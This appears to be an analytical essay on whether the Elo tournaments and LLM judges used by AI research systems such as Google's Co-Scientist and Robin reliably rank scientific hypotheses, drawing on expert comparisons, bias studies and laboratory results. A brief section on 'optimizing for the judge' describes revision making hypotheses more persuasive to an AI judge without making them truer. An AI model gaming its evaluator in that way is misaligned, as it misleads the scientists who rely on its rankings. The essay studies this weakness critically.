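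Some hypotheses go unproposed only because nobody knew enough about two distant fields to connect them. Gottweis and colleagues hope that Co-Scientist will find these, and they point to its suggestion that a cancer drug might treat liver fibrosis. Such an idea scores no higher for novelty than one that specialists considered and rightly dismissed, so another part of the ranking has to distinguish them.

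## Whether the internal rating tracks quality

Co-Scientist relies on its Elo ratings to improve its hypotheses, according to Gottweis and Natarajan in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (2025). If higher-rated hypotheses were not better, a longer run would only produce hypotheses that win more matches.

### Google's evidence

Google's most direct test used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from the "diamond" subset as if they were research goals. The system produced several answers to each question and ran a tournament among them. The researchers grouped the answers into 50-point rating bands and calculated the percentage correct in each. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct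 78.4% of the time.

Each band mixes answers to different questions, so accuracy could rise with the rating even if the judge were poor at choosing between answers to the same question. Easy questions may produce more one-sided matches, and so higher ratings for the winners. The researchers also plotted the accuracy of Gemini 2.0, the model Co-Scientist was built on, for the same bands, which gives some idea of how hard the questions in each band were.

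The 78.4% figure also depends on both how well the system produces answers and how well it chooses between them. If 75% of all the answers had been correct, picking one at random would have done nearly as well, but if only 60% had been correct, the tournament would have added a great deal. A useful comparison would be a majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no judge.

Gottweis and colleagues also followed the ratings over 203 research goals and found that they rose as the system spent more time on a goal. Real improvement would produce this pattern, but so would a growing pool of hypotheses. Even if all the hypotheses were equally good and the judge decided every match by tossing a coin, the standard Elo formula with an update constant of 32 would spread the ratings out, with a standard deviation of about 53 points after many matches. As the pool grew from ten hypotheses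 to a hundred, the top rating would then rise on average from about 1280 to about 1330.

Seven experts wrote 15 open research goals in their own fields and gave their best guess at a solution to each. As Co-Scientist spent more time on these goals, its hypotheses came to be rated higher than other models' answers and the experts' guesses. But the ratings came from the same kind of tournament that Co-Scientist had used to develop its hypotheses. It had revised them over many rounds in response to reviews and match results, an advantage the experts did not have. An expert's correct guess could lose to a wrong hypothesis with a more detailed mechanism.

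Gottweis and colleagues also used a panel of four LLM judges to compare the results. A panel depends less on one model's preferences, but it helps only if its members make different mistakes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this with newer models on 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. In the contests where three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent.

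Some of that overlap may come from voters who made odd choices, because each contest had only one vote. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which 12 models judged 1,460 contests. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. These results are for chatbot answers, not research hypotheses, but they are a reason not to treat four LLM judges as independent of one another.

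Google researchers Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge the main weakness of their rating, that it is an automatic evaluation "not based on an independent ground truth". They call the improvement over time a gain in "self-rated quality" and say the system needs better automatic evaluation.

### What an AUC of 0.6 means

Gottweis and colleagues tested parts of the system separately. In one test, they measured how well its review scores distinguish correct hypotheses from incorrect ones, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct hypothesis scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was between 0.629 and 0.634 on GPQA. On hypotheses from recent papers, it ranged from 0.521 in the weakest condition to 0.597 in the strongest.

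With an AUC of 0.6, a correct hypothesis scores higher than an incorrect one in 60 out of 100 pairs. A laboratory would notice the effect only over many choices. Suppose it has 100 hypotheses, 20 of them correct, and tests the 20 with the highest scores. If the scores of the correct and incorrect hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, it will test about six correct ones, compared with an average of four if it chose at random. Two extra successes could be valuable when each experiment takes months, but the laboratory would still miss about 14 of the 20 correct hypotheses. With an AUC of 0.521, the scores would hardly help.

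These figures describe review scores, not Elo ratings. The tournament might do better, since many comparisons can average out random mistakes. But the judge reads the reviews before each match, so it can easily miss the same errors the reviewer missed. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) suggests that AI judges may reproduce people's average scores for research proposals without consistently telling stronger proposals from weaker ones.

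The evidence that refinement makes hypotheses more accurate is even weaker. Refinement raised precision, roughly the share of hypotheses that were correct, by 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 11. The interval is compatible with a substantial improvement, no effect or slight harm. A larger test would be worthwhile because Co-Scientist uses much of its computation to refine hypotheses.

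### From exam questions to open hypotheses

The GPQA test is reasonable evidence that the rating tracks correct answers to exam questions. Concluding that a highly rated hypothesis deserves an experiment also requires assuming that open hypotheses are enough like exam questions, and that correct hypotheses tend to be the significant ones.

Open hypotheses are probably harder to judge than exam questions. Experts already know the answers to GPQA's questions, so a model may have learned the relevant facts in training. Some of the questions may even have been in its training data, since they have been public since 2023. A research hypothesis concerns something nobody has established. The model can check whether a hypothesis fits known facts, but several incompatible hypotheses may fit equally well.

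Each GPQA question has one correct answer among its four options, and a system that gives many answers will usually produce it at least once. But the hypotheses a system proposes about the cause of ALS could all be wrong, or several could be partly right. A judge that is good at spotting the one correct answer may be much worse at ranking such hypotheses.

The component tests provide some direct evidence. The reviews separated correct from incorrect hypotheses less well on recent papers, which are closer to what Co-Scientist handles in practice, than on GPQA exam questions. The highest AUC for the papers was 0.597, and the lowest for GPQA was 0.629. The difference is small and the two sets may differ in other ways, but a skeptic would expect a difference in this direction.

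### From correctness to significance

Even a perfect result on GPQA would not show that the rating tracks significance, because the test only marks answers right or wrong. A right answer about a minor detail of chemistry counts as much as one about a basic law of physics. Testing for significance would require pairs of true hypotheses that differ in importance, such as one that identifies a cause of most cases of ALS and one that identifies a cause of a rare form.

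Correctness matters for significance in some cases. A drug that doesn't work helps no patients, however important the disease. When every candidate has the same aim and would bring the same benefit if it worked, ranking by the chance of being right is close to ranking by value. A search for existing drugs that kill leukemia cells is roughly such a case, so the GPQA result is more relevant to that search than to explaining how resistance genes spread.

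Scientists also seem to favor hypotheses they think are likely to be true. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (also titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*), Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. In a statistical model of how willing the scientists were to adopt a hypothesis, its perceived probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A defender of Google's inference could therefore argue that a rating that tracks truth also tracks what scientists want.

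Bao and colleagues interpret this preference as aversion to risk, since failed experiments are expensive. Being willing to adopt an idea is also different from judging it significant. A safe hypothesis can suit a scientist who needs results before a grant runs out, even if it would add little to the field. The scientists did not rate importance separately, so we cannot tell from the survey how closely importance correlates with probability.

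*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives examples of research that was judged mostly correct but not very informative. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed five papers on questions that AI agents had formulated. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers are themselves LLM judges.

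Tournaments can also favor well-executed work over important ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) examines a tournament in which LLM judges compared complete economics papers. A paper's ranking correlated more strongly with the quality of its execution (0.398) than with the quality of its idea (0.216). This makes sense for finished papers, which contain far more data and analysis than hypotheses do. But Co-Scientist's hypotheses include mechanisms and experimental plans, so a minor idea with a well-planned test could also rank highly.

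For these reasons, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting correctness, novelty and significance separately. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, makes a similar division, using automated checklists to judge whether a submission met the direction set for it and leaving scientific merit to experts. The checklists matched experts on all 41 judgments of whether a submission had met its direction.

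### Bias toward the second hypothesis

Co-Scientist's debates cannot end in a tie, so when two hypotheses are about equally good, something irrelevant may decide the outcome. Gottweis and colleagues report a bias toward the hypothesis shown second.

The direction of this bias depends on the judge. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) reports a strong bias toward the first of two chatbot answers, which is weaker in more capable models. If a judge picks the second of two equal hypotheses 60% of the time, being second is worth about 70 Elo points. Random ordering would spread this advantage evenly but add noise to every result. Always putting new hypotheses second would raise their ratings.

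Han and Kim controlled for answer order by judging every contest twice, once in each order, and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. Their five judges, all fairly recent models, gave the same verdict in both orders in 78.5% to 89.4% of contests. The second comparison doubles the computation needed for judging, which is a serious drawback for a tournament that already uses a lot.

### A judge from the same family

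Gemini both writes and judges Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Researchers have found that some models prefer text from their own family, although the effect varies. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored their own company's systems more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favored Anthropic's. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a similar difference for research proposals, with Claude-4.8 more biased toward its own family than Qwen3.6-27B, which had almost no such bias.

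This preference matters less in an ordinary Co-Scientist tournament, because Gemini wrote nearly all the entries. It matters more when Gemini compares its own hypotheses with an expert's guess or an answer from another company's model, as it did for the 15 research goals. It could also put scientists who enter their own hypotheses at a disadvantage.

Shared mistakes are a problem even in an ordinary tournament. If Gemini has wrongly learned from the literature that a certain enzyme is absent from nerve cells, it may never propose a hypothesis involving the enzyme. If it does, the reviewer may reject the hypothesis and the judge may agree. More matches would not help. Han and Kim found that for three of their five judges, up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots often failed to reproduce the human voters' conclusion. Opus failed on 8 of 23 pairs and Luna on 16.

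Changing the judge can also change which system's ideas win. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) uses Elo ratings to compare systems that generate research ideas, including the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist and a new system called InsightAgents. Both judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred InsightAgents when the results were averaged over all the criteria, but they disagreed on one criterion. On that criterion, InsightAgents scored 77% against the AI Scientist with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and 34% with Claude Opus 4.8.

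### Optimizing for the judge

Co-Scientist's judge compares hypotheses over many rounds, which makes any flaw in the judge more important. Suppose a hypothesis's appeal to the judge is the sum of its quality and its polish, which are unrelated and follow bell curves, and polish has twice the standard deviation of quality. Polish will then account for four-fifths of the winner's expected lead in appeal over the average hypothesis. The share may grow when the Evolution agent rewrites the winners, because it is easier to make a hypothesis sound better than to make it truer.

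Researchers could use the GPQA questions to test whether revision makes wrong answers more persuasive, by checking whether wrong answers beat right ones more often after several rounds of revision than before. The overall correlation between rating and accuracy could hide this effect, since it can stay positive even while the best-written wrong answers rise in the ratings.

### Preferences that form cycles

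An LLM judge's preferences can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews research on such cycles and concludes that they are common, vary between models and tasks, and become more frequent with weaker judges. Any ordering of three hypotheses in a cycle must contradict at least one of the judge's verdicts.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are easy to count without knowing which hypotheses are good. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, so a rate close to that would suggest that the ranking is mostly noise. A low rate would be less informative, because a judge that always picked the longer text would never produce a cycle, even though its ranking would not measure quality.

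Some of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison may also come from how it spaces out the scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares it with scoring papers one at a time, using human scores as the standard. Pairwise comparison initially did better, but its advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for where each method placed its scores. The two methods seem to have ranked the papers about equally well. If this holds for hypotheses, a tournament makes it easier to pick a top five when scoring one at a time gives mostly 8s and 9s, but it may not pick better hypotheses.

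### Giving the rating an outside reference

Elo ratings are relative to a pool, so a hypothesis can reach the top by beating bad ones. One remedy is to let the judge reject both hypotheses in a pair. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated ideas, with "Both Bad" as a possible verdict. However, their main ranking counts this verdict as a draw, so two bad ideas affect the ratings in the same way as two equally good ones, and only the separate record of verdicts shows which pairs the judges rejected.

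Another remedy is to add items of known quality to the pool. *LigBench* (2026) compares each new idea with related papers from a collection of 11,164, taken from three machine learning conferences and different acceptance categories. A high rating then means that the idea did well against papers whose reception is known. The judge is still a language model, so its biases remain, but people can check whether it ranks the known papers sensibly. Co-Scientist could similarly add old hypotheses whose outcomes are known, as long as the model did not recognize them.

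A more radical approach takes the ranking away from the language model. In Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, an LLM only proposes hypotheses, which take the form of mathematical models. A program then weights each model m according to the data D:

p(m | D) ∝ p(m) × p(D | m)

Here p(m) is the model's weight before the data came in, and p(D | m) is the probability it assigned to the observed data. A model gains weight by predicting the data better than the other models, so a persuasive description makes no difference. The program also chooses the next experiment by estimating which result would best distinguish between the remaining models.

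Murphy designed the method for cases where experiments are expensive. In the main tests, on simulated chemical reactions, blood glucose and a neuron, it used at most 25 experiments per system. But the method needs hypotheses that make numerical predictions, and few of Co-Scientist's hypotheses do when it first ranks them. The data needed to choose between them often don't exist yet either. Fit to data also doesn't measure significance, since the best model of an unimportant reaction would still rank first.

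### The reply that experts agreed

Google's best answer to the charge of circularity is a comparison with human judgment. On 11 of the research goals, experts preferred Co-Scientist's results to those of other models. Gottweis and Natarajan write that these preferences "appeared to be concordant" with the Elo ratings, but note that the sample was small. The experts' opinions did not shape the hypotheses during the tournament, so their agreement is better evidence than another rise in the rating would be.

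But the experts were comparing Co-Scientist with other models, and a rating can identify the better system without identifying that system's best hypothesis. In Han and Kim's results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked nine chatbots in almost the same order as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Its agreement with the voters on individual contests was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the overall order is enough for a company comparing systems, but a scientist choosing between two hypotheses on the same list needs agreement on individual contests.

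## How far the rankings agree with experts

Google's experts only slightly preferred Co-Scientist's answers on 11 research goals. Gottweis and colleagues asked the expert who had written each goal to rank four unlabeled answers, one from Co-Scientist and three from other models, from best to worst. Co-Scientist's mean rank was 2.36, compared with 2.5 for random ranking.

Co-Scientist's mean rank of 2.36 over 11 goals corresponds to a total of 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance. Assuming no ties, experts ranked it above another model in 18 of 33 comparisons, or 55%. Random rankings would produce a total of 26 or less about 39% of the time. If one expert had ranked Co-Scientist two places worse on one goal, its mean would have been 2.55, which is worse than the 2.5 expected by chance.

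The four ranks for each goal average 2.5, so the other three models had an average rank of 2.55, which puts the best of them within 0.2 places of Co-Scientist. Co-Scientist would have needed a mean rank of about 1.8 for a result that good to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The evidence may be weaker than 11 goals suggest, because only seven experts wrote the original 15 goals. Some of them must have judged more than one, and an expert who prefers detailed mechanisms would tend to favor the same model each time. A study this small could also miss a real advantage, so Co-Scientist may be clearly better than the other models or no better at all.

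The experts also rated the answers from 1 to 5. Co-Scientist averaged 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The impact rating is the closest thing to a judgment of significance in Google's evaluation, and it is barely above the middle of the scale. Gottweis and Natarajan report that the experts considered Co-Scientist's answers more novel and potentially more important than the other models' answers. But if the ratings varied by about one point from goal to goal, each average would have a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points, so only a large gap between two models would be good evidence of a real difference.

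In Google's other expert evaluation, nine oncologists gave generally favorable ratings to 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. A clinician had already removed weak proposals, so the ratings reflect the clinician's judgment as well as Co-Scientist's output. They also don't show how many weak proposals the clinician removed.

Favorable ratings also can't show whether Co-Scientist put the proposals in the right order. To test that, researchers could mix high-ranked and low-ranked proposals, hide the ranks, and see whether oncologists preferred the high-ranked ones. If they also included the proposals that the clinician would have removed, they could see how much the screening contributes.

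### Robin's judge and its experts

Ghareeb and colleagues tested Robin's ranking more directly by comparing the judge's top ten hypotheses with the experts' top ten. On average, 7.25 hypotheses appeared in both lists.

How impressive this is depends on the length of the list. If the judge picked ten hypotheses at random from a list of N, each would have a 10/N chance of being in the experts' top ten, so the expected overlap would be:

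10 × 10/N = 100/N

For a list of 15 hypotheses, chance alone would produce an overlap of 6.7, so an overlap of 7.25 would be barely better than chance. For the 30 drugs that Robin normally ranks, chance would produce 3.3. Ghareeb and colleagues don't give the length of the list in this test, but they describe the overlap as more than double what chance would produce. That implies at least 28 hypotheses, which fits the usual 30.

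With 30 hypotheses, random picking would produce an overlap of seven or more only about once in 200 tries. The judge's result is 59% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the judge had learned something about what the experts wanted, and much stronger evidence than Google's result for Co-Scientist.

The overlap between the judge's top ten and the experts' choices doesn't show how well the judge orders those ten hypotheses. If seven match, the three that don't could all be in the judge's top five. This matters because laboratories may test fewer than ten; Ghareeb and colleagues tested five drugs in their first round.

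The judge and experts can also agree because both favor drugs already known to work, which doesn't help anyone find a new treatment. When Robin proposed ten drugs for glaucoma, its list included ripasudil, which Japan had already approved for that disease. The judge is told to give the most weight to existing evidence, so it would probably rank such a drug highly, and so would most specialists. A harder test would use only drugs with little direct evidence for the disease in question, where experts have to weigh mechanisms and risks.

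### Why consistency is not accuracy

Ghareeb and colleagues also gave the judge and the experts the same comparisons more than once. The judge picked the same hypothesis 88% of the time, and the experts 61% of the time.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, one that always picked the first report would make the same choice every time, as long as the order stayed the same. Developers can also make a language model more consistent by reducing the randomness in its word choices, but this wouldn't improve its knowledge of drugs.

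An inconsistent expert may still be a good guide if the errors are random. Suppose an expert favors one hypothesis in each pair, with equal strength across pairs, but sometimes picks the other. An expert who repeats 61% of their choices on seeing the same pairs again would then be picking the favored hypothesis about 73% of the time. If the same expert judged a pair five times, the majority of those choices would go to the favored hypothesis nearly nine times out of ten.

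The experts' inconsistency also limits any judge's measured agreement with them. A judge that always picked the hypothesis an expert tends to prefer would still match that expert's individual choices at most about 73% of the time. The top-ten comparison can show higher agreement because a ranking combines many choices, so some of the random errors cancel out.

### Who tested the prompt

The judge's prompt was based on experts' choices between pairs of Robin's hypotheses, so it matters whether the same experts supplied the rankings used to test it. Ghareeb and colleagues do not say whether they did, or how many experts took part.

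If the test reused the choices that Gemini had read when writing the prompt, the overlap mainly shows that Gemini summarized those choices well. New choices by the same experts would be better evidence, because the judge would have had to apply the experts' preferences to unfamiliar drugs. But those preferences might still be peculiar to a few people. For example, a specialist in eye disease might favor drugs that can be given as eye drops, and the judge would learn to do the same.

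To test whether the judge had learned standards that specialists share, researchers would need rankings from experts who did not contribute to the prompt, covering drugs that were not used in it. They should also measure how much those experts agree with one another. If two experts typically share six of their top ten, a judge that shares 7.25 with them is doing very well, but if they share nine, its rankings fail to capture something the experts agree on.

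Ghareeb and colleagues themselves suggest that bringing Robin's proposals and evaluations closer to human scientific judgment could make its hypotheses more reliably good.

### Scientists rating ideas about their own papers

Bao and colleagues tested language models against a much larger group of scientists. They used the same general kind of judge as Co-Scientist and Robin, but did not evaluate either system. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a language model extract from each the puzzle it addressed, the background to the puzzle, and the scientists' own hypotheses.

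One example from Bao and colleagues concerns small loans to groups of poor borrowers, in which every member is responsible if one fails to repay. The puzzle is why these loans have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals. The human hypothesis is that members monitor and pressure one another. The researchers gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background, and the models proposed their own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the human hypothesis.

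Each paper's author received five of the machine-made hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible. After passing a test on what the criteria meant, the author rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt it. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings.

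Fewer than 5% of those invited supplied ratings. The raters resembled the rest of those invited in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI, which makes the low response less worrying, but they may have differed in ways that are harder to measure, such as how curious they were about AI's ideas.

Authors are unusually well-informed judges of hypotheses about their own puzzles, but they also have a stake in the answers they have already published, and this had some effect on their ratings. They gave hypotheses that resembled their own higher scores for feasibility and probability but lower scores for novelty. They were also more willing to adopt those hypotheses, even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for all three scores.

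Bao and colleagues treat this preference as a bias, and some of it probably is. But an author who has tested a hypothesis and found support for it has good reason to think a similar one is likely to be true. The preference is also fairly small. A rise of 0.1 in similarity, on a measure where identical texts score 1, went with an increase of only about 0.13 points in willingness to adopt, on the nine-point scale. A one-point rise in perceived probability went with an increase more than twice as large.

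The same preference could affect Google's comparison. Its experts had written down their own best guesses at solutions, so they may have favored whichever model came closest to those guesses. Although that would be a sensible way to recognize a correct answer, it would work poorly for good answers they had not thought of.

The scientists preferred probable hypotheses in every field, but less strongly in social science than in biology and medicine. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI's ideas, even though they rated the quality of those ideas about the same as others did. A judge could therefore agree with experts about how likely a hypothesis is to be true but not about whether to work on it.

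The three quality scores, together with similarity, seniority, field and previous AI use, accounted for about 40% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Some of the rest is surely noise, and some may reflect how important the scientists thought each hypothesis was, which the survey did not measure.

### How well language models matched the scientists

Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same criteria and nine-point scale as the scientists. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings.

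A correlation can be turned into something closer to what a tournament does. If two sets of ratings follow bell curves and have correlation r, the chance that they put a random pair of hypotheses in the same order is:

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r at 0.35, this is about 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

The models' ratings also clustered too narrowly, a little above the middle of the scale, and instructing the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Telling a model to judge as a particular scientist, described through that scientist's own ideas, usually improved its ratings a little. It did not significantly improve the ratings of the model that had web search, and it made that model's novelty ratings less accurate.

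For a more direct test, Bao and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had rated one higher than the other. In one method, a model scored each hypothesis separately, and the one with the higher score won. In the other, the model saw both hypotheses and picked the better one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model and the scientist agreed.

| Model | Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
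|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 58% | 60% | 53% |

Most of the results for separate scores are worse than guessing, probably because of ties rather than because the models had the order backward. A model that gives both hypotheses a 7 gets no credit for that pair. The scores are still of little use to someone who has to choose between hypotheses.

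The results for direct comparison are more relevant to Co-Scientist and Robin, whose judges also compare hypotheses directly. Bao and colleagues describe existing automated judges as performing near chance, which slightly understates these results. With 5,000 pairs, guessing would rarely score above 52%, so even the lowest score reflects some ability. But the models disagreed with the scientist on about four pairs in ten, and logically equivalent rewording of a question could change their answers.

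Reward models predict which of two texts people would prefer. Three general-purpose ones agreed with the scientists on 47% to 55% of pairs. Simpler measures of novelty, such as how many word sequences in a hypothesis don't appear in the background text, also did little better than guessing. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better than all of these.

The three judges date from 2025, and current models may match scientists more closely. Co-Scientist's and Robin's judges also had more information, because they read reviews or literature reports before choosing. The model with web search did better, which suggests that such material helps. But the scientists' hypotheses were deliberately different from one another, while Co-Scientist often compares similar ones, which are probably harder to tell apart.

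### What agreement can prove when experts disagree

The judge agreed with a scientist 61% of the time, and scientists may not agree with one another much more often. Only one scientist rated each set of hypotheses in the survey, so Bao and colleagues used peer reviews to estimate how often experts agree. They collected reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025, most of them in computer science. When one reviewer scored one of two papers from the same conference higher, another reviewer's scores favored the same paper 61% of the time.

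The 61% figure happens to equal the consistency of Robin's experts, but those experts were repeating their own choices, while the conference figure compares the judgments of different people, usually four. The first reviewer of one paper is normally not the first reviewer of the other, so a harsh reviewer can make the better paper look worse. Two people who had both read both papers would probably agree more often. Bao and colleagues therefore call 61% a floor that any reliable model should exceed.

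They also write that existing automated judges fall below this floor. Nearly all the results in the table do, but o4-mini Deep Research reached 61% for both probability and novelty when it compared hypotheses directly. The comparison with the floor is only rough, because the reviewers gave overall scores to finished papers, while the models judged single qualities of short hypotheses.

One way to interpret the 61% is to suppose that each paper has a true quality, that reviewers perceive it with independent errors, and that both quality and errors follow bell curves. By the formula above, 61% agreement between two reviewers then corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. A perfect judge, who knew every paper's true quality, would agree with a single reviewer on only about 70% of pairs. An automated judge that scored 61% would therefore do as well as another reviewer, and would be a little over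 halfway from guessing (50%) to the best possible result (about 70%).

Comparing the judge with the average of several reviewers would make it easier to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one, because under the same assumptions a perfect judge would agree with the average of five reviewers on about 82% of pairs. Google's 11-goal comparison would have benefited from this, since only the person who wrote each goal gave an opinion on it.

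The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, but they often aren't. A judge that always agreed with the early critics of the bacterial theory of ulcers would have been wrong too, and adding raters from the same field would have made the wrong verdict look more certain.

Testing a judge against reviewers' average score also assumes that a paper has one true quality. Reviewers can disagree because one of them has misread the paper, but also because one cares most about treating patients and the other about understanding the disease. Averaging reduces the effect of misreadings, but when reviewers differ in what they value, it produces a compromise that neither may hold. A judge that matches the average therefore reflects a particular view of what matters.

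### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts' opinions of an idea can also change once somebody has tried it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up the same team's 2024 study, which compared ideas from human researchers and a language model. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. In that study, 49 researchers contributed ideas, and 79 reviewed both the human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel.

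For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an AI system that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the method.

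Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the average scores, out of 10, before and after the work.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
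| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which changed little except in the overall score. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if each review is counted separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant.

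Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for how closely the researchers had followed the original idea. Those working on AI ideas spent less time on them, about 94 hours compared with 113, but were slightly more familiar with their topics.

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One found it hard to predict the outcome of an AI-generated idea for reducing bias, but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method had worked, and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures.

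Some AI ideas also called for experiments that were too expensive. One proposed adapting a model's answers to different cultures and having native speakers judge the results. A reviewer of the idea had singled out the evaluation by native speakers as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Even when Si and colleagues left those six out, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

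For a ranking, the fall in the average score matters less than changes in the order of the ideas, since the order would be the same if every AI idea had lost two points. The scores given before the work were mostly only weakly correlated with those given after it. Among the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas rated most exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting than the others once the results were in. With only 24 AI ideas, that reversal could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the first reviewers could tell which ideas would turn out well.

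This weakens the case for using experts' first impressions to validate a ranking. A judge that reproduced the first reviewers' scores perfectly would have been a poor guide to which of these projects to fund. Google's experts also saw hypotheses without results when they rated the 11 sets of answers.

Drug researchers may be better at forecasting than these reviewers were, because they can draw on animal studies and clinical trials of the same drug, while a new prompting method has no such record. The AI's ideas also came from a 2024 model, and newer models may propose experiments that researchers can afford.

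## What laboratory results and accepted papers show about the rankings

Laboratory results are a better check than reviewers' first impressions on whether highly ranked hypotheses are true. Si and colleagues found that an idea can impress reviewers and then fail, whereas a laboratory test can measure directly whether a drug slows the growth of cancer cells. Several of Co-Scientist's and Robin's hypotheses have done well in the laboratory, and one of the AI Scientist's papers has passed peer review at a workshop. How far these successes support the rankings depends on how the lower-ranked hypotheses would have done.

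### Three rankings with the same hit rate

Suppose a system ranks 100 drugs, a laboratory tests the top ten, and six of them work. The table shows three invented situations that would all produce this result.

| Ranking | Top ten that work | Other 90 that work | Expected hits from ten drugs picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 | 9 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Useless | 6 | 54 (60%) | 6 |
| Harmful | 6 | 72 (80%) | 7.8 |

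With the useful ranking, the laboratory finds four times as many working drugs as it would by picking at random. With the useless one it does no better than random, and with the harmful one it does worse. Repeating the tests on the same ten drugs would not show which ranking it has. To find out, the laboratory needs the base rate, which is the share of all the candidates that would work. A low hit rate is equally hard to interpret without the base rate, since one hit in ten would be an excellent result if only one candidate in a thousand works.

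Crediting the ranking is even harder when experts choose from the top of the list. Suppose a system fills a shortlist of 30 drugs at random, and six of them work. Oncologists who know the disease well might pick five, including three that work. The hit rate would again be 60%, but all of the skill would have come from the oncologists.

### Leukemia drugs

The oncologists picked five drugs from the shortlist of 30, and Gottweis and colleagues tested them on leukemia cells. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

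Three hits out of five are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. The researchers report no tests of the 25 drugs the oncologists did not choose, or of a random sample from the original 2,300. Some success was also likely from the start, because doctors already use binimetinib for melanoma and pacritinib for a bone marrow cancer.

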